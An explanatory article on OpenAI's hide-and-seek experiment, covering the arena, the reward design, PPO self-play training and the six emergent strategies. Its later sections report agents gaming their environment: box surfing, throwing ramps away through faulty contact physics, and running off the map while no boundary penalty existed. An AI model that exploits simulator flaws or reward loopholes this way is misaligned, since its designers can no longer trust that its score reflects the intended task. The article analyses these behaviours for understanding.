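# Tool use and physics exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, and what watching the games can show

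## The game, the simulator and the training

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a 2019 study in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The agents developed six strategies in turn, including building shelters out of boxes and using ramps to get over walls. When OpenAI published the results, it said it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies.

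Seven OpenAI researchers did the work: Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider, Todor Markov, Yi Wu, Glenn Powell, Bob McGrew and Igor Mordatch. They posted their paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, online on 17 September 2019 and revised it in February 2020. It was a poster at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The team also released several trained agents and the code that generates the arenas, so outsiders can run and watch their own games.

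### The arena and one episode

A game, called an *episode*, lasts 240 time steps. At the start of each one, the simulator creates a new arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and immovable walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them better barricades than cubes. The number and position of the rooms change between episodes, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a floor plan. The agents are spheres that slide and turn on the floor.

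The first 96 steps, 40% of the episode, are the *preparation phase*, when hiders can run away or rearrange objects but seekers cannot move. The seekers can then move, and the two teams play for reward over the remaining 144 steps. A *rollout* is a recorded episode that a researcher can replay as video.

At each of those 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 if any seeker sees any hider. Every seeker receives the opposite. During the preparation phase everyone receives zero. To keep the agents nearby, any agent that goes outside a square 18 metres on a side receives −10. The reward has no term for boxes, ramps, walls or shelters.

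An invented episode with two hiders and two seekers shows how the sums work out.

| Steps | What happens | Each hider | Each seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–96 | The hiders drag two boxes across a doorway; the seekers wait | 0 | 0 |
| 97–126 | No seeker has a hider in view | +30 | −30 |
| 127–166 | One seeker sees one hider through a gap between the boxes | −40 | +40 |
| 167–240 | The hiders close the gap and stay out of view | +74 | −74 |
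| Total | | +64 | −64 |

If seekers have at least one hider in view for *k* of the 144 steps, each hider ends with 144 − 2*k*, here 144 − 80 = 64. The score is the same whether the seekers see one hider or both. The hider who stayed concealed from step 127 to step 166 still lost 40 points over those steps, so each hider has a reason to help keep its teammates hidden. If one seeker had also left the square for a single step, its total would have fallen to −74.

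Dragging the boxes earned the hiders nothing at the time. If the same hiders had left the doorway open, and a seeker had found them at step 110 and kept them in view to the end, they would have had 13 good steps and 131 bad ones, for a total of −118. The 182-point gap between the two games is the only part of the reward that favors moving boxes, and it arrives long after the hiders have moved them. A single pair of games would also be a poor guide, since the layout and the opponents' movements vary, so training has to detect the effect across very many games.

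### What an agent observes and what it can do

The simulator gives each agent numbers rather than a picture. An agent receives its own position and velocity, and the position, velocity and size of any box, ramp or other agent that is within a 135-degree cone in front of it and in its line of sight. Each agent also has 30 range sensors, spaced evenly around its body, that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, much like a robot's lidar. An agent can therefore detect that something is close behind it, but not what it is.

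The agents receive a ramp as a labelled object with coordinates, so they don't have to learn to recognise it from pixels, but they still have to learn from scratch what it can be used for.

There are three kinds of action:

- *Moving* applies a force along the two horizontal axes and a twist around the vertical one, each in a limited number of strengths.
- *Grabbing* binds the agent to the closest object in front of it and within a short reach, for as long as the agent keeps the action switched on.
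- *Locking* fixes an object in place. Only the team that locked it can unlock it again.

The agents have no actions for climbing, jumping or building. Anything they do that looks like one of these is a long sequence of pushes, grabs and locks. Under the ownership rule for locks, if a hider locks a box during preparation, the seekers cannot move it until the hiders unlock it.

### The network that chooses the actions

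Each agent has a *policy*, a trained neural network that turns its observations into its next action. All agents in the main experiment share the same network weights, but each acts on its own observations and keeps its own memory. The default model has 1.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is far fewer than today's language models have.

The network first converts each object and agent in view into a vector, a short list of numbers. One shared function encodes all boxes, so the network does not need separate knowledge of each box. The vectors then go through an attention layer, which OpenAI compares to the attention in transformers, the architecture behind language models, though it works over objects instead of positions in a text. For each object, the layer computes how much weight to give every other object and combines their information accordingly, so a box's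 vector can include information about the ramp beside it. Anything the agent cannot see gets a weight of zero. The result does not depend on the order in which the simulator lists the objects, and the same network can handle three boxes or nine.

The network then pools all this into a single vector of fixed size and passes it to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that keeps a set of numbers and updates them at each time step. An LSTM can let the agent act on things no longer in view, such as a ramp it passed twenty steps ago, but the architecture alone doesn't show what information these agents retain. Finally, the network outputs probabilities for each possible movement, for grabbing and for locking. The agent draws its action from those probabilities, so even a fixed policy can act differently in the same situation.

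### How training changes the policy

At the start the parameters are random and so is the play. Agents bump about, and sometimes a hider happens to be behind a wall at the right moment. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that good outcomes followed and lowers the probability of actions that bad outcomes followed. Good here means a high sum of future rewards, in which later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones:

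$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1.

The raw sum would be a misleading grade for an action, because a hider in a closed room will collect a high sum whatever it does next, while a hider in the open with three seekers around it will collect a low one. A separate neural network, the *value network*, therefore learns to predict the sum from the current situation. Training then grades each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better things went than the value network predicted.

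During training, the value network receives the complete state of the arena, including what is behind walls and behind the agent, while the policy network receives only what its agent can observe. This gives the agent no unfair advantage in the game, because the value network never picks an action and is not used after training. The extra information only makes the value network's grades more accurate, which Baker and colleagues checked by also training agents without it.

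The rule for adjusting the policy is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had already used for OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, and for Dactyl, its robotic hand. PPO limits how far one batch of games can move the policy. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ is the advantage, then PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

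where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. Take a situation in which the policy grabs a box 10% of the time, and suppose grabbing turned out better than predicted. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, the update gains by raising the probability to 12% and gains nothing by going further. The agents then play new games with the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats. The small steps guard against a lucky run of games wrecking a policy that mostly works, and the price is that learning takes an enormous number of games. Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the fourth of the six strategies. On their distributed system that took 34 hours.

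### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The agents trained by *self-play*, which means they played against copies of themselves as they improved, not against a programmed opponent. The seekers and hiders were therefore usually about evenly matched, and neither side faced an opponent so strong that every game ended the same way.

Before the experiment, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had described the idea that this kind of competition can drive learning without a teacher. Their DeepMind paper, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, used the term *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt to one another. They give the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board,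 and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player answers every black stone with a white one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from having an opponent who also learns.

A "challenge" in this sense is a change in how well a policy does relative to its alternatives. In hide-and-seek, a seeker that searches rooms efficiently does well until hiders learn to block the doors. The same search then earns −1 at nearly every step, though the rules haven't changed, and any movement that gets a seeker past the boxes becomes worth far more than before. Pursuing reward now leads the seeker to new behavior without any built-in curiosity. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

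They also say that self-play can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, so two learners can cycle through the strategies forever without becoming more capable. The same can happen in self-play when a policy forgets how to beat its earlier versions, because old tricks then start to work again. Training by self-play is therefore not evidence that agents progressed. Whether hide-and-seek produced a real succession of skills has to be tested. It also depends on what the arena permits, since the succession stops once there are no new counter-strategies for either team to find.

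### What the physics engine computes

The physics engine, the program that calculates how bodies move and what happens when they touch, determines what is possible in the arena. OpenAI used MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which its *Overview* describes as a general-purpose engine for robotics, biomechanics, animation and machine learning. The company Roboti developed MuJoCo. Google DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and made it open source in May 2022, well after the experiment.

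A physics engine does not follow motion continuously. It advances the world in jumps of a short time $h$. At each jump it adds up the forces on every body, including gravity, the agents' own pushes and the forces at points of contact, and derives the accelerations. In the standard scheme that MuJoCo's *Computation* sets out, it then updates velocity $v$ and position $q$ from acceleration $a$:

$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

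These jumps are the engine's own and are usually finer than the 240 steps at which the agents choose their actions.

Contact between bodies is the hard part to simulate. Real solids hardly overlap, but exact rules for rigid bodies with friction lead to equations that can take a great deal of computation to solve. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which let two bodies overlap a little while a force pushes them apart. Its documentation defends this as one of several approximations to physical reality, and argues that all real materials deform somewhat. The length of each jump in time also affects how far bodies overlap. A box sliding at 3 metres per second covers 3 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so with jumps of that length it can be clear of a wall at one moment and almost 3 centimetres inside it at the next. The engine then has to produce a force that corrects the overlap. Shorter jumps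 make the simulation more accurate and stable but also slower, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs billions of steps. MuJoCo lets the user choose the length, and its documentation warns that the simulation becomes unstable if the jumps are too long.

The agents experience only the simulator's physics. Their reward depends on whether the seekers can see the hiders, not on whether a box moves realistically, so they can exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact between objects just as they can use the boxes.

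## The six strategies seen in recorded games

OpenAI's researchers recognised the six strategies mainly by watching games. For each strategy, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes a strip of pictures that follows a single episode, showing where the boxes go and how the seekers respond. The researchers also used what they had seen to discuss why the agents had only mixed success on other tasks. "From viewing its behavior, we know", they wrote, that the agent can move objects precisely enough to build a shelter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which draws on interviews with the team, the programmers gave the agents oversize heads, wide smiles and bright eyes partly to make them easy to observe.

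Baker and colleagues warn that as such environments grow, "qualitative observation will become intractable". Their own experiment was already too big for anyone to watch in full. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, an article for the news site Inverse, that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, about 4,000 at a time. At one minute per game, a person would need about 950 years to watch them all. In their paper, Baker and colleagues do not report how many games they watched or which of them watched.

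A strip of pictures from one episode proves that the agents did something at least once, but it can't show how often they did it, and somebody chose which episode to show. The team also had curves of reward and object movement, which help show how often something happened, but nobody could have learned from a curve of box movement alone that a seeker was riding on a box.

### When each strategy appeared

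Baker and colleagues date most of the strategies by the number of episodes the agents had played. They give no such figure for surf defence, the last of the six, so its figure below comes from Quanta Magazine. The hours are rough estimates, calculated as if the agents always played at the speed OpenAI reported for its default model, 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes played so far | Hours of training |
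|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | From early in training | |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million | 6 |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | 26 |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | 28 |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 98 |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million | 118 |

The last figure comes to just under five days, which fits the duration that Baker gave Benson.

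These episode counts are approximate. Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, while the paper puts it at 380 million. The paper also has two figures for ramp defence. The intervals between strategies add up to 110 million episodes, but the default model needed 132.3 million, and Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference. Whichever figures are right, the strategies appeared in the same order, with a long wait before box surfing.

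### Chasing, and the first forts

At first, the agents scurried forwards and backwards like confused toddlers, as Quanta Magazine put it. Seekers then learned to chase hiders and keep them in view, and hiders learned to run away. Neither side was using the objects yet.

Seekers score at every step with a hider in view, so chasing a hider scores much more than glimpsing one. Running helps a hider if it ends up behind something that blocks the view, but a seeker can usually go around a wall that a hider can get behind. A team that only runs has to keep every member out of sight for 144 steps while the seekers are free to search. This gives hiders an incentive to find a place that seekers can't enter.

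After about 25 million episodes the hiders began to make such places. In a typical game, a hider uses the preparation phase to:

1. go to a box and grab it;
2. drag the box into a doorway, or up against a wall or another box;
3. let go of the box and lock it;
4. repeat this with other boxes until no gap is left, and stay inside.

Sometimes the hiders close off an existing room, and sometimes they push several boxes together to make a shelter of their own.

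Locking the boxes matters as much as dragging them, because seekers can grab boxes too and could pull an unlocked barricade apart when the preparation phase ends. The order of the steps also matters. A hider that locks a box before it reaches the doorway has to unlock it and start again, and a hider that locks itself outside can't use the shelter it built.

A complete fort earns every hider the maximum of 144 points and makes the seekers' skill at searching useless. The forts have no roof, however, so seekers can still get in, but only over the walls.

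### Ramps as a way in, and the hiders' answer

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use a ramp. A seeker drags the ramp to the fort, leaves its high end against the barrier, runs up it and drops in among the hiders, who are now in a small space with the seeker, enclosed by the fort they built. One seeker is enough, since the whole team scores when any member sees a hider.

The agents have no jump action and their push is purely horizontal, so it may seem odd that they can climb at all. The ramp turns part of the horizontal push into upward motion. Suppose an agent of mass $m$ pushes with a horizontal force $F$ against a slope at an angle $\theta$ to the floor. Ignoring friction, it can climb from a standing start if the part of its push that points up the slope is greater than the part of its weight that points down it:

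$$F\cos\theta > mg\sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a slope of 30 degrees, the agent needs a push of about 58% of its own weight. Against a vertical wall, $\cos\theta$ is zero and no push is large enough. A run-up lets an agent climb somewhat steeper slopes than the formula suggests. This is textbook mechanics applied to the rules of the game, with an invented angle, but it explains why the same agent can get over a wall with a ramp and not without one.

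Once the seekers had learned to use ramps, any ramp they could reach and move was a threat to any fort. Only about 10 million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase, far from where they would build, and lock them there. They then built the fort as before.

Baker and colleagues don't say why this step took so much less training than the one before it. It was probably faster because the hiders already had nearly all the skills they needed. They had spent tens of millions of episodes grabbing, dragging and locking objects, and now had to do the same with a different object and destination. In the earlier step, the seekers had to learn to place a ramp from scratch, and a ramp in the wrong place or facing the wrong way didn't help them.

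A hider that takes a ramp to the edge has fewer of its 96 steps left for the fort. The trip is worthwhile only if seekers are good enough with ramps to make an undefended fort useless. At 50 million episodes, seekers weren't yet that good, so the trip would have wasted time.

This defence also has a weakness, because locking the ramp stops it from moving but doesn't stop a seeker from running up it. This seems harmless at the edge of the arena, where there is nothing nearby worth climbing onto. At this point, the researchers suspected that the agents had run out of new strategies.

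### Box surfing

About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and the next new strategy. Seekers then began to use the locked ramps after all. Box surfing takes a seeker through the following steps:

1. It finds a box that the hiders haven't locked and drags it to the edge of the arena, next to a locked ramp.
2. It lets go, runs up the ramp and moves across onto the top of the box.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
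4. It moves towards the hiders' fort, and the box travels with it.
5. At the fort, it looks down over the barrier or drops inside.

Seekers need the ramp because the boxes are too high to climb without one, Quanta Magazine reports. A ramp helps only at the wall it leans on, but a seeker on top of a box can ride it to wherever the hiders are. This makes the long detour to the edge of the arena worthwhile.

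Step 4 is strange because people can't normally travel across a room by standing on a crate and holding on to it. Baker and colleagues explain that the move action puts a force on the agent whether or not it is on the ground, and that if the agent is grabbing the box beneath it, the box moves too. A force diagram shows why these two rules are enough. OpenAI did not publish one, so the diagram is inferred from the published rules and ordinary mechanics.

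Imagine a seeker on top of a box, moving to the right. Four horizontal forces matter:

- The move action pushes the seeker to the right with force $F$.
- The grab holds the seeker back, to the left, with force $R$, because the box resists being moved.
- The same grab pulls the box to the right with force $R$.
- Friction from the floor pushes the box to the left with force $f$.

If the seeker has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$, and they speed up together at a rate $a$, then

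$$F - R = ma \qquad \text{and} \qquad R - f = Ma$$

Adding the two equations removes $R$, because the grab pulls equally hard in both directions:

$$F - f = (m + M)\,a$$

The seeker and the box therefore move together whenever $F$ exceeds the maximum friction from the floor. As a made-up example, if the seeker has a mass of 10 kilograms, the box has a mass of 20 kilograms, the push is 100 newtons and the friction is 40 newtons, the pair accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the grab transmits 80 newtons to the box.

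The exploit works because the simulator applies $F$ directly to the seeker, and no other object in the arena receives an equal push in the opposite direction. The effect is the same as if someone standing off the box were pulling the seeker with a rope.

A person on a crate has no such rope. To move right, they have to push something left with their feet, and the only thing under their feet is the crate. If they also pull the crate to the right with their hands, the push and the pull act on it in opposite directions. However strong the person is, the forces between them and the crate cancel when the two equations are added. $F$ disappears, leaving only friction from the floor, which can slow a moving crate but can't drive one steadily forward. The person can't glide across the room, but they can shift the crate a little at a time by throwing their weight about, as people do on office chairs,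 because sudden jerks make the crate grip the floor at one moment and slip at the next.

Both rules are necessary. If the seeker pushed while standing on the box without grabbing it, only friction between the seeker and the top of the box would pull the box along. That friction can be no greater than $\mu mg$, where $m$ is the seeker's mass and $\mu$ measures how well the surfaces grip. It would have to overcome friction at the floor of up to $\mu(m + M)g$, where $M$ is the box's mass, since the floor carries the weight of both. If the surfaces grip equally well, the second number is always larger, so the seeker would slide off before the box moved. The grab prevents this by fixing the seeker's position relative to the box. The rule for grabbing sets a maximum distance between the agent and the object but doesn't require the agent to stand beside the object, so a seeker can grab the box it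 is standing on.

The simulator calculates surfing a box in almost the same way as dragging one. A seeker dragging a box across the floor is also moved by a force that doesn't come from pushing against the ground, and it passes part of that force to the box through the grab. The total mass is the same, and so is the total friction if the seeker and the box slide equally well. Nothing in the game marks the change from dragging to riding. On the floor, the designers' shortcut for movement makes an agent look like an ordinary animal or vehicle driving itself along. The shortcut becomes obvious only when an agent leaves the ground and keeps accelerating.

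Box surfing works even if the engine calculates every contact accurately, unlike ramp throwing, in which hiders exploit faulty contact physics. Box surfing does violate real mechanics, because the rule for moving agents, which was there from the first episode, applies a force with no equal and opposite force.

Baker and colleagues don't explain why it took so long, but the difficulty of completing the whole sequence may be the reason. Steps 1 to 3 earn nothing on their own, and a box beside a locked ramp doesn't help a seeker unless it climbs onto the box. Once there, the seeker can ride the box only if it happens to grab and push at the same time. The seekers must do all of this within the 144 time steps after their release, against hiders who are by now good at building forts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the sequence only after the agents have done something close to it by chance.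 The hiders also had to leave ramps in climbable positions and boxes unlocked.

### Locking the spare boxes

Once seekers had learned to surf on boxes, they could ride any box that was left unlocked. The hiders had been leaving several unlocked because they often needed only some of the boxes for their fort. In the last of the six strategies, the hiders locked all the boxes in place before building the fort, including the ones they didn't need.

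This works for the same reason that surfing does. The grab ties the seeker to the box, so if the box can't move, neither can a seeker that holds on to it. A locked object stays at its current position and angle, however hard an agent pushes it. In the force diagram, the lock supplies the leftward force needed to cancel $F$. The seeker can let go and walk around on top of the box, but it can then only look out from the edge of the arena. Locking the box early also prevents the first step of surfing, in which the seeker drags the box to a ramp.

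Surf defence takes little time per box, but the total can be large. A hider only has to get close enough to a spare box to lock it, without dragging it anywhere. An arena can hold nine boxes and two ramps, however, and the hiders have 96 steps. A single hider securing all eleven objects would have fewer than nine steps for each, including travel and building the fort. Three hiders who split the work would have about 26 steps of one hider's time per object.

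No source reports that the seekers overcame this defence. Quanta Magazine reports that it appeared after 458 million games, and Benson puts the whole experiment at nearly 500 million. That left less than a tenth of the training, and the seekers had needed far more than that to respond to ramp defence with box surfing. The absence of a seventh strategy in this run is therefore only weak evidence that none was possible in the arena.

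### How the hiders share the work

All the hiders' strategies after the first have to fit into the same 96 steps, so larger teams should have an advantage if their members don't get in one another's way. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The team therefore gets more done, but each member does less. For every 100 boxes that a lone hider locks, two hiders lock 125, or about 63 each, and three lock 136, or about 45 each. Some decline per hider is to be expected, since each arena has a limited number of boxes, a fort needs only so many, and a hider whose teammate has already closed the doorway has less left to do.

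Baker and colleagues describe this as a division of labour. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. Two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one, because they would start in different places and find different boxes. The recordings provide more direct evidence. Benson reports that the agents often worked together on forts, and in a replay an observer can check whether one hider goes to the second doorway while its teammate is busy at the first.

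It is unclear how much each hider responds to what its teammate is doing. All agents share one set of network weights, and nobody assigns a hider to the doors or the ramps at the start of an episode. Any difference in what two hiders do must therefore come from what each observes and remembers, and from randomness in how they choose actions. If each hider simply went to the nearest unlocked box, the two would head in different directions in many arenas. More elaborate coordination would look the same, and both would raise the number of locked boxes.

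Teammates share a reward, so a hider that is already safe still gains by locking a ramp or closing a gap that threatens only its teammate. Seekers have less need to divide their work, since one good climber or surfer can earn the full reward for the team.

### A simpler arena with a different ramp defence

OpenAI also trained agents in a simpler version of the game that it calls the quadrant arena. The arena has a single room in one corner of the floor, rather than a new arrangement of rooms in each episode. The room's walls already provide most of a fort, so the hiders don't need to work out where to build. They use boxes to block the way in.

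As in the main arena, seekers can use a ramp to get over the wall, but here the hiders respond by taking the ramp into the room with them. The seekers then have nothing to climb and stay outside.

Pictures in Quanta Magazine show both responses. In one, the hiders keep a ramp inside their makeshift fort, and in another they lock it where the seekers can't use it. Both deprive the seekers of a ramp during the preparation phase, but they leave the seekers with different options. A ramp locked at the edge of the arena can still be climbed, which made box surfing possible. A ramp inside a closed room is out of reach, and the boxes are too high to climb without one. If the hiders in the main arena had always taken both ramps inside, the seekers would have had no way to get onto a box and surf.

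The hiders may have had practical reasons not to bring the ramps into their fort. The main arena has two ramps, and a fort made of a few boxes may have little room for them. Dragging a ramp inside also takes time, and the hiders then have to close the gap it came through. Baker and colleagues don't compare how much time and space the alternatives take. The quadrant arena shows that the form of a strategy can depend on the floor plan. The list of six therefore describes what agents did in one family of arenas, and a different building would have produced a somewhat different list.

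One of the trained policies OpenAI released is for the quadrant arena, so outsiders can look for this ramp defence in new episodes instead of relying on the pictures the researchers selected.

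## Exploits and other unplanned behaviour seen in recorded games

The recorded games also show behaviour outside the six strategies. OpenAI posted four short clips under the heading "Surprising behaviors". They show box surfing, hiders running off with a box for good, hiders getting rid of ramps, and seekers launching themselves into the air. In a separate game that the team built with the same kinds of agents and boxes, the hiders unexpectedly walled their opponents into a corner.

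OpenAI captioned each clip in about a sentence, and the technology news site Packt Hub repeated the captions in its report. OpenAI didn't publish a diagnosis, such as a record of the forces involved or a comparison with a corrected simulator. Anyone explaining the two ramp clips has to infer the cause from the captions, the rules of the game, the released code and the physics engine's documentation.

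### Hiders that ran away for good

In the simplest example, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly. According to the caption that Packt Hub repeats, they learned to do this in rare cases when the designers had not added an explicit penalty for leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues add that the hiders shielded themselves with the boxes as they ran.

The physics engine was working correctly when the hiders ran away with a box. Without a penalty for running far away, a distant hider that is out of sight scores as well as one in a fort. The preparation phase also gives hiders a long head start on seekers, which have the same kind of body and the same actions. The hiders probably took a box because it blocks the view from behind, even though it slows them down, but OpenAI doesn't explain why they took it.

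The remedy was a penalty of −10 for each step outside the 18-metre square. Even a perfectly hidden hider gets −9 per step there, which is less than it would get for standing in front of a seeker inside the square. Agents can still cross the boundary, but training soon makes this unlikely.

OpenAI indicates frequency for only one of the clips, with thes phrase "in rare cases". The caption is about what hiders learn, so the phrase probably means that hiders learned to run away in few training runs, not that they ran away in a few games of every run. OpenAI gives no count of either.

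### How the engine handles overlapping bodies

The two ramp clips are harder to explain, because they may involve errors in how MuJoCo calculates contact. The engine lets bodies overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. MuJoCo's documentation describes how the engine calculates this force.

At each jump in time, a collision detector looks for bodies that touch or overlap. For each pair it returns a point, a direction and a distance $r$, which is negative when the bodies overlap. The engine then computes a target acceleration, as if a damped spring connected the two surfaces:

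$$a^* = -b\,v - k\,r$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the bodies are separating, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $b$ is its damping. A deeper overlap produces a stronger push. Finally, the engine mixes this target with $a_0$, the acceleration that the bodies would have had without the contact. For a single isolated contact, the result is approximately

$$a = d\,a^* + (1-d)\,a_0$$

where $d$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the contact is. A perfectly hard contact would need $d = 1$, which MuJoCo doesn't allow. Anything that presses against a wall therefore sinks into it a little.

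In ordinary play this hardly matters. Suppose an agent pushes a ramp against a wall hard enough to accelerate it at 10 metres per second squared if the wall were not there. The ramp comes to rest when $a$ and $v$ are both zero, at a depth of

$$\frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{a_0}{k}$$

With invented values of 0.9 for $d$ and 2,500 per second squared for $k$, the ramp sinks in by less than half a millimetre. If the agent pushes ten times as hard, the ramp sinks in ten times as far.

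A large overlap can launch an object, especially if the engine removes it quickly. Suppose a ramp is at rest 3 centimetres inside a wall, and the contact is so stiff ($k$ = 10,000 per second squared) that the engine removes the whole overlap in one time step of a hundredth of a second. The ramp then has to move at 3 metres per second. By the next step it is clear of the wall and the contact has ended, but the ramp keeps its speed. If it is moving upward, it rises about 46 centimetres under Earth's gravity.

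Damping did not absorb this motion because it acts only on bodies that are already moving, and the ramp was at rest when the engine calculated the push. With the same stiffness, suitable damping and time steps of a thousandth of a second, the ramp eases out over dozens of steps and stays near the wall, so the launch in this example comes entirely from the length of the time step.

An object can also come out on the wrong side of a wall. Judging from the general rules for contacts, once an object is more than halfway through, its shortest way out is on the far side, and a force pushes it out in that direction. High speed alone is an unlikely cause. A ball with a radius of 20 centimetres would have to travel 25 centimetres after first contact for its centre to pass the middle of a wall 10 centimetres thick. Covering that distance in a single time step of a hundredth of a second would require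 a speed of 25 metres per second. More likely, something forces the object into the wall over several time steps, or one bad correction throws it hard at another surface.

MuJoCo's users can limit such errors by shortening the time steps or letting the software choose the damping. They can also switch on a check that works backwards from the computed motion to the forces behind it. The solver usually stops before it reaches an exact answer, and the check shows when it is too far off. MuJoCo's current documentation describes a newer, optional method that keeps stiff elements stable however long the time steps are, but loses some of the engine's other mathematical properties. Baker and colleagues' paper doesn't give the contact settings or the length of the time steps, so we can't tell from the numbers above how often such errors occurred in hide-and-seek.

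### Hiders that threw the ramps away

According to the caption given by Packt Hub, hiders in the ramp-throwing clip "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area". The caption names the part of the simulator at fault but doesn't explain what the hiders did to a ramp or how the engine responded.

OpenAI's design of the grab action suggests one way a ramp could end up inside a wall. In the released code, a grab is a *weld*, a constraint that holds an object at a fixed position and angle relative to the agent. The code records both when the grab begins, and the engine then applies whatever forces are needed to restore them. If a hider turns on the spot while holding a ramp near a wall, the far end of the ramp swings round much faster than the hider moves, which could drive the ramp well into the wall.

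The engine then has to satisfy two incompatible constraints, a weld that pulls the ramp towards its place beside the hider and a contact that pushes it out of the wall. The hider is usually free to move, so it gives way. If the hider is also wedged against something, both constraints stay partly violated and large forces can build up. By default, the code also lets several agents grab the same object, and each grab adds another weld. Any of these situations could produce an overlap that makes a ramp fly off or pass through a wall, but nobody has published evidence of which one the hiders used.

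When an agent locks an object, the code sets the lower and upper limits for each direction in which the object can move to its current position. MuJoCo's documentation advises against using such narrow limits to hold something in place, mainly because an explicit constraint is faster to compute. The limits are also soft, meaning that restoring forces hold a locked object in place. If a hider locked a ramp that was partly inside a wall, these forces would keep pulling the ramp back as the contact forces pushed it out. This too is only a possible cause.

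It is easier to see why hiders would want to throw a ramp away. Seekers can still use a locked ramp for box surfing. A ramp outside the square is much less useful to them because of the boundary penalty. Suppose a seeker spends $n$ steps outside to fetch one, is charged 10 points for each of them, and then has a hider in view for every remaining step. It ends with

$$-11n + (144 - n) = 144 - 12n$$

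A seeker that stays inside and never sees anyone ends with a score of −144. Fetching the ramp improves on that score only if the seeker is outside for fewer than 24 steps. In practice the limit is far lower, because the seeker also needs time to drag the ramp to the fort and climb it. If the ramp has landed behind an outer wall, the seeker may not be able to reach it.

If hiders had reliably thrown ramps away, the sequence of strategies might have stopped at four. In the simpler quadrant arena, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for leaving or for taking an object outside. Hiders there can't lock ramps, so they would have had even more to gain from throwing them out. The rule would discourage that, although Baker and colleagues don't say why they introduced it.

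### Seekers that launched themselves

Seekers found a use for ramps that OpenAI also classed as exploitation. Tech Monitor, another technology news site, reports that a seeker can launch itself upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Its description doesn't mention contact physics.

The first needs no error in the engine. A seeker that runs up a ramp at speed $v$ leaves the top with an upward speed of $v\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the slope, and rises a further

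$$\frac{(v\sin\theta)^2}{2g}$$

A seeker that leaves a 30-degree ramp at 5 metres per second would rise about 32 centimetres above the top of the ramp under Earth's gravity, as a skateboarder would. Unlike a skateboarder, the seeker can still push itself forward in the air with its move action, as it does in box surfing, so it can keep heading for the far side of the wall.

The second explanation is that the contact solver corrects an overlap badly. A seeker running at full speed may wedge itself into the narrowing gap between the wall and a ramp at a suitable angle, overlapping both. The wall then pushes the seeker back and the slope pushes it back and up, while its own push holds it in the corner. It can escape most easily by moving upward, and if the overlap is deep, it may leave much faster than it arrived. This would explain why the ramp has to be at the right angle.

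A researcher could tell an ordinary leap from a numerical error with two tests, neither of which OpenAI reports. The first is to check the energy. A seeker running at 5 metres per second would rise only about 1.3 metres if it turned all its motion into height, plus whatever its push contributed on the way. If it goes much higher than that, the contact calculation has added energy. The second is to repeat the same run-up with shorter time steps in the simulation. An ordinary leap should stay about the same, while one caused by a numerical error should shrink or disappear.

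Until someone runs the games, it is unclear where normal ramp use, the third strategy, ends and the exploit begins. The only difference may be how fast a seeker goes over the top of a fort. Baker and colleagues describe even normal ramp use as seekers learning "to jump over obstacles".

### Seekers walled into a corner

The fifth behaviour comes from the *food protection game*, one of several variants that Baker and colleagues trained alongside hide-and-seek. Being seen doesn't matter in this game. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square two-thirds as wide as the walled room. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker gains 3 points and every hider loses 3, so each of the two seekers can earn up to 150 points and each of the three hiders can lose up to 150.

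An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move for the first 100, both teams can move for the next 40, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. The hiders have seven elongated boxes, and whatever they build has to hold through the last 60 steps, when they can't repair it.

The designers expected this to lead the hiders to build a large fort covering as much of the food as possible, but they never did. After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders instead learned to find the seekers during the preparation phase, push them into a corner of the room and shut them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising to us".

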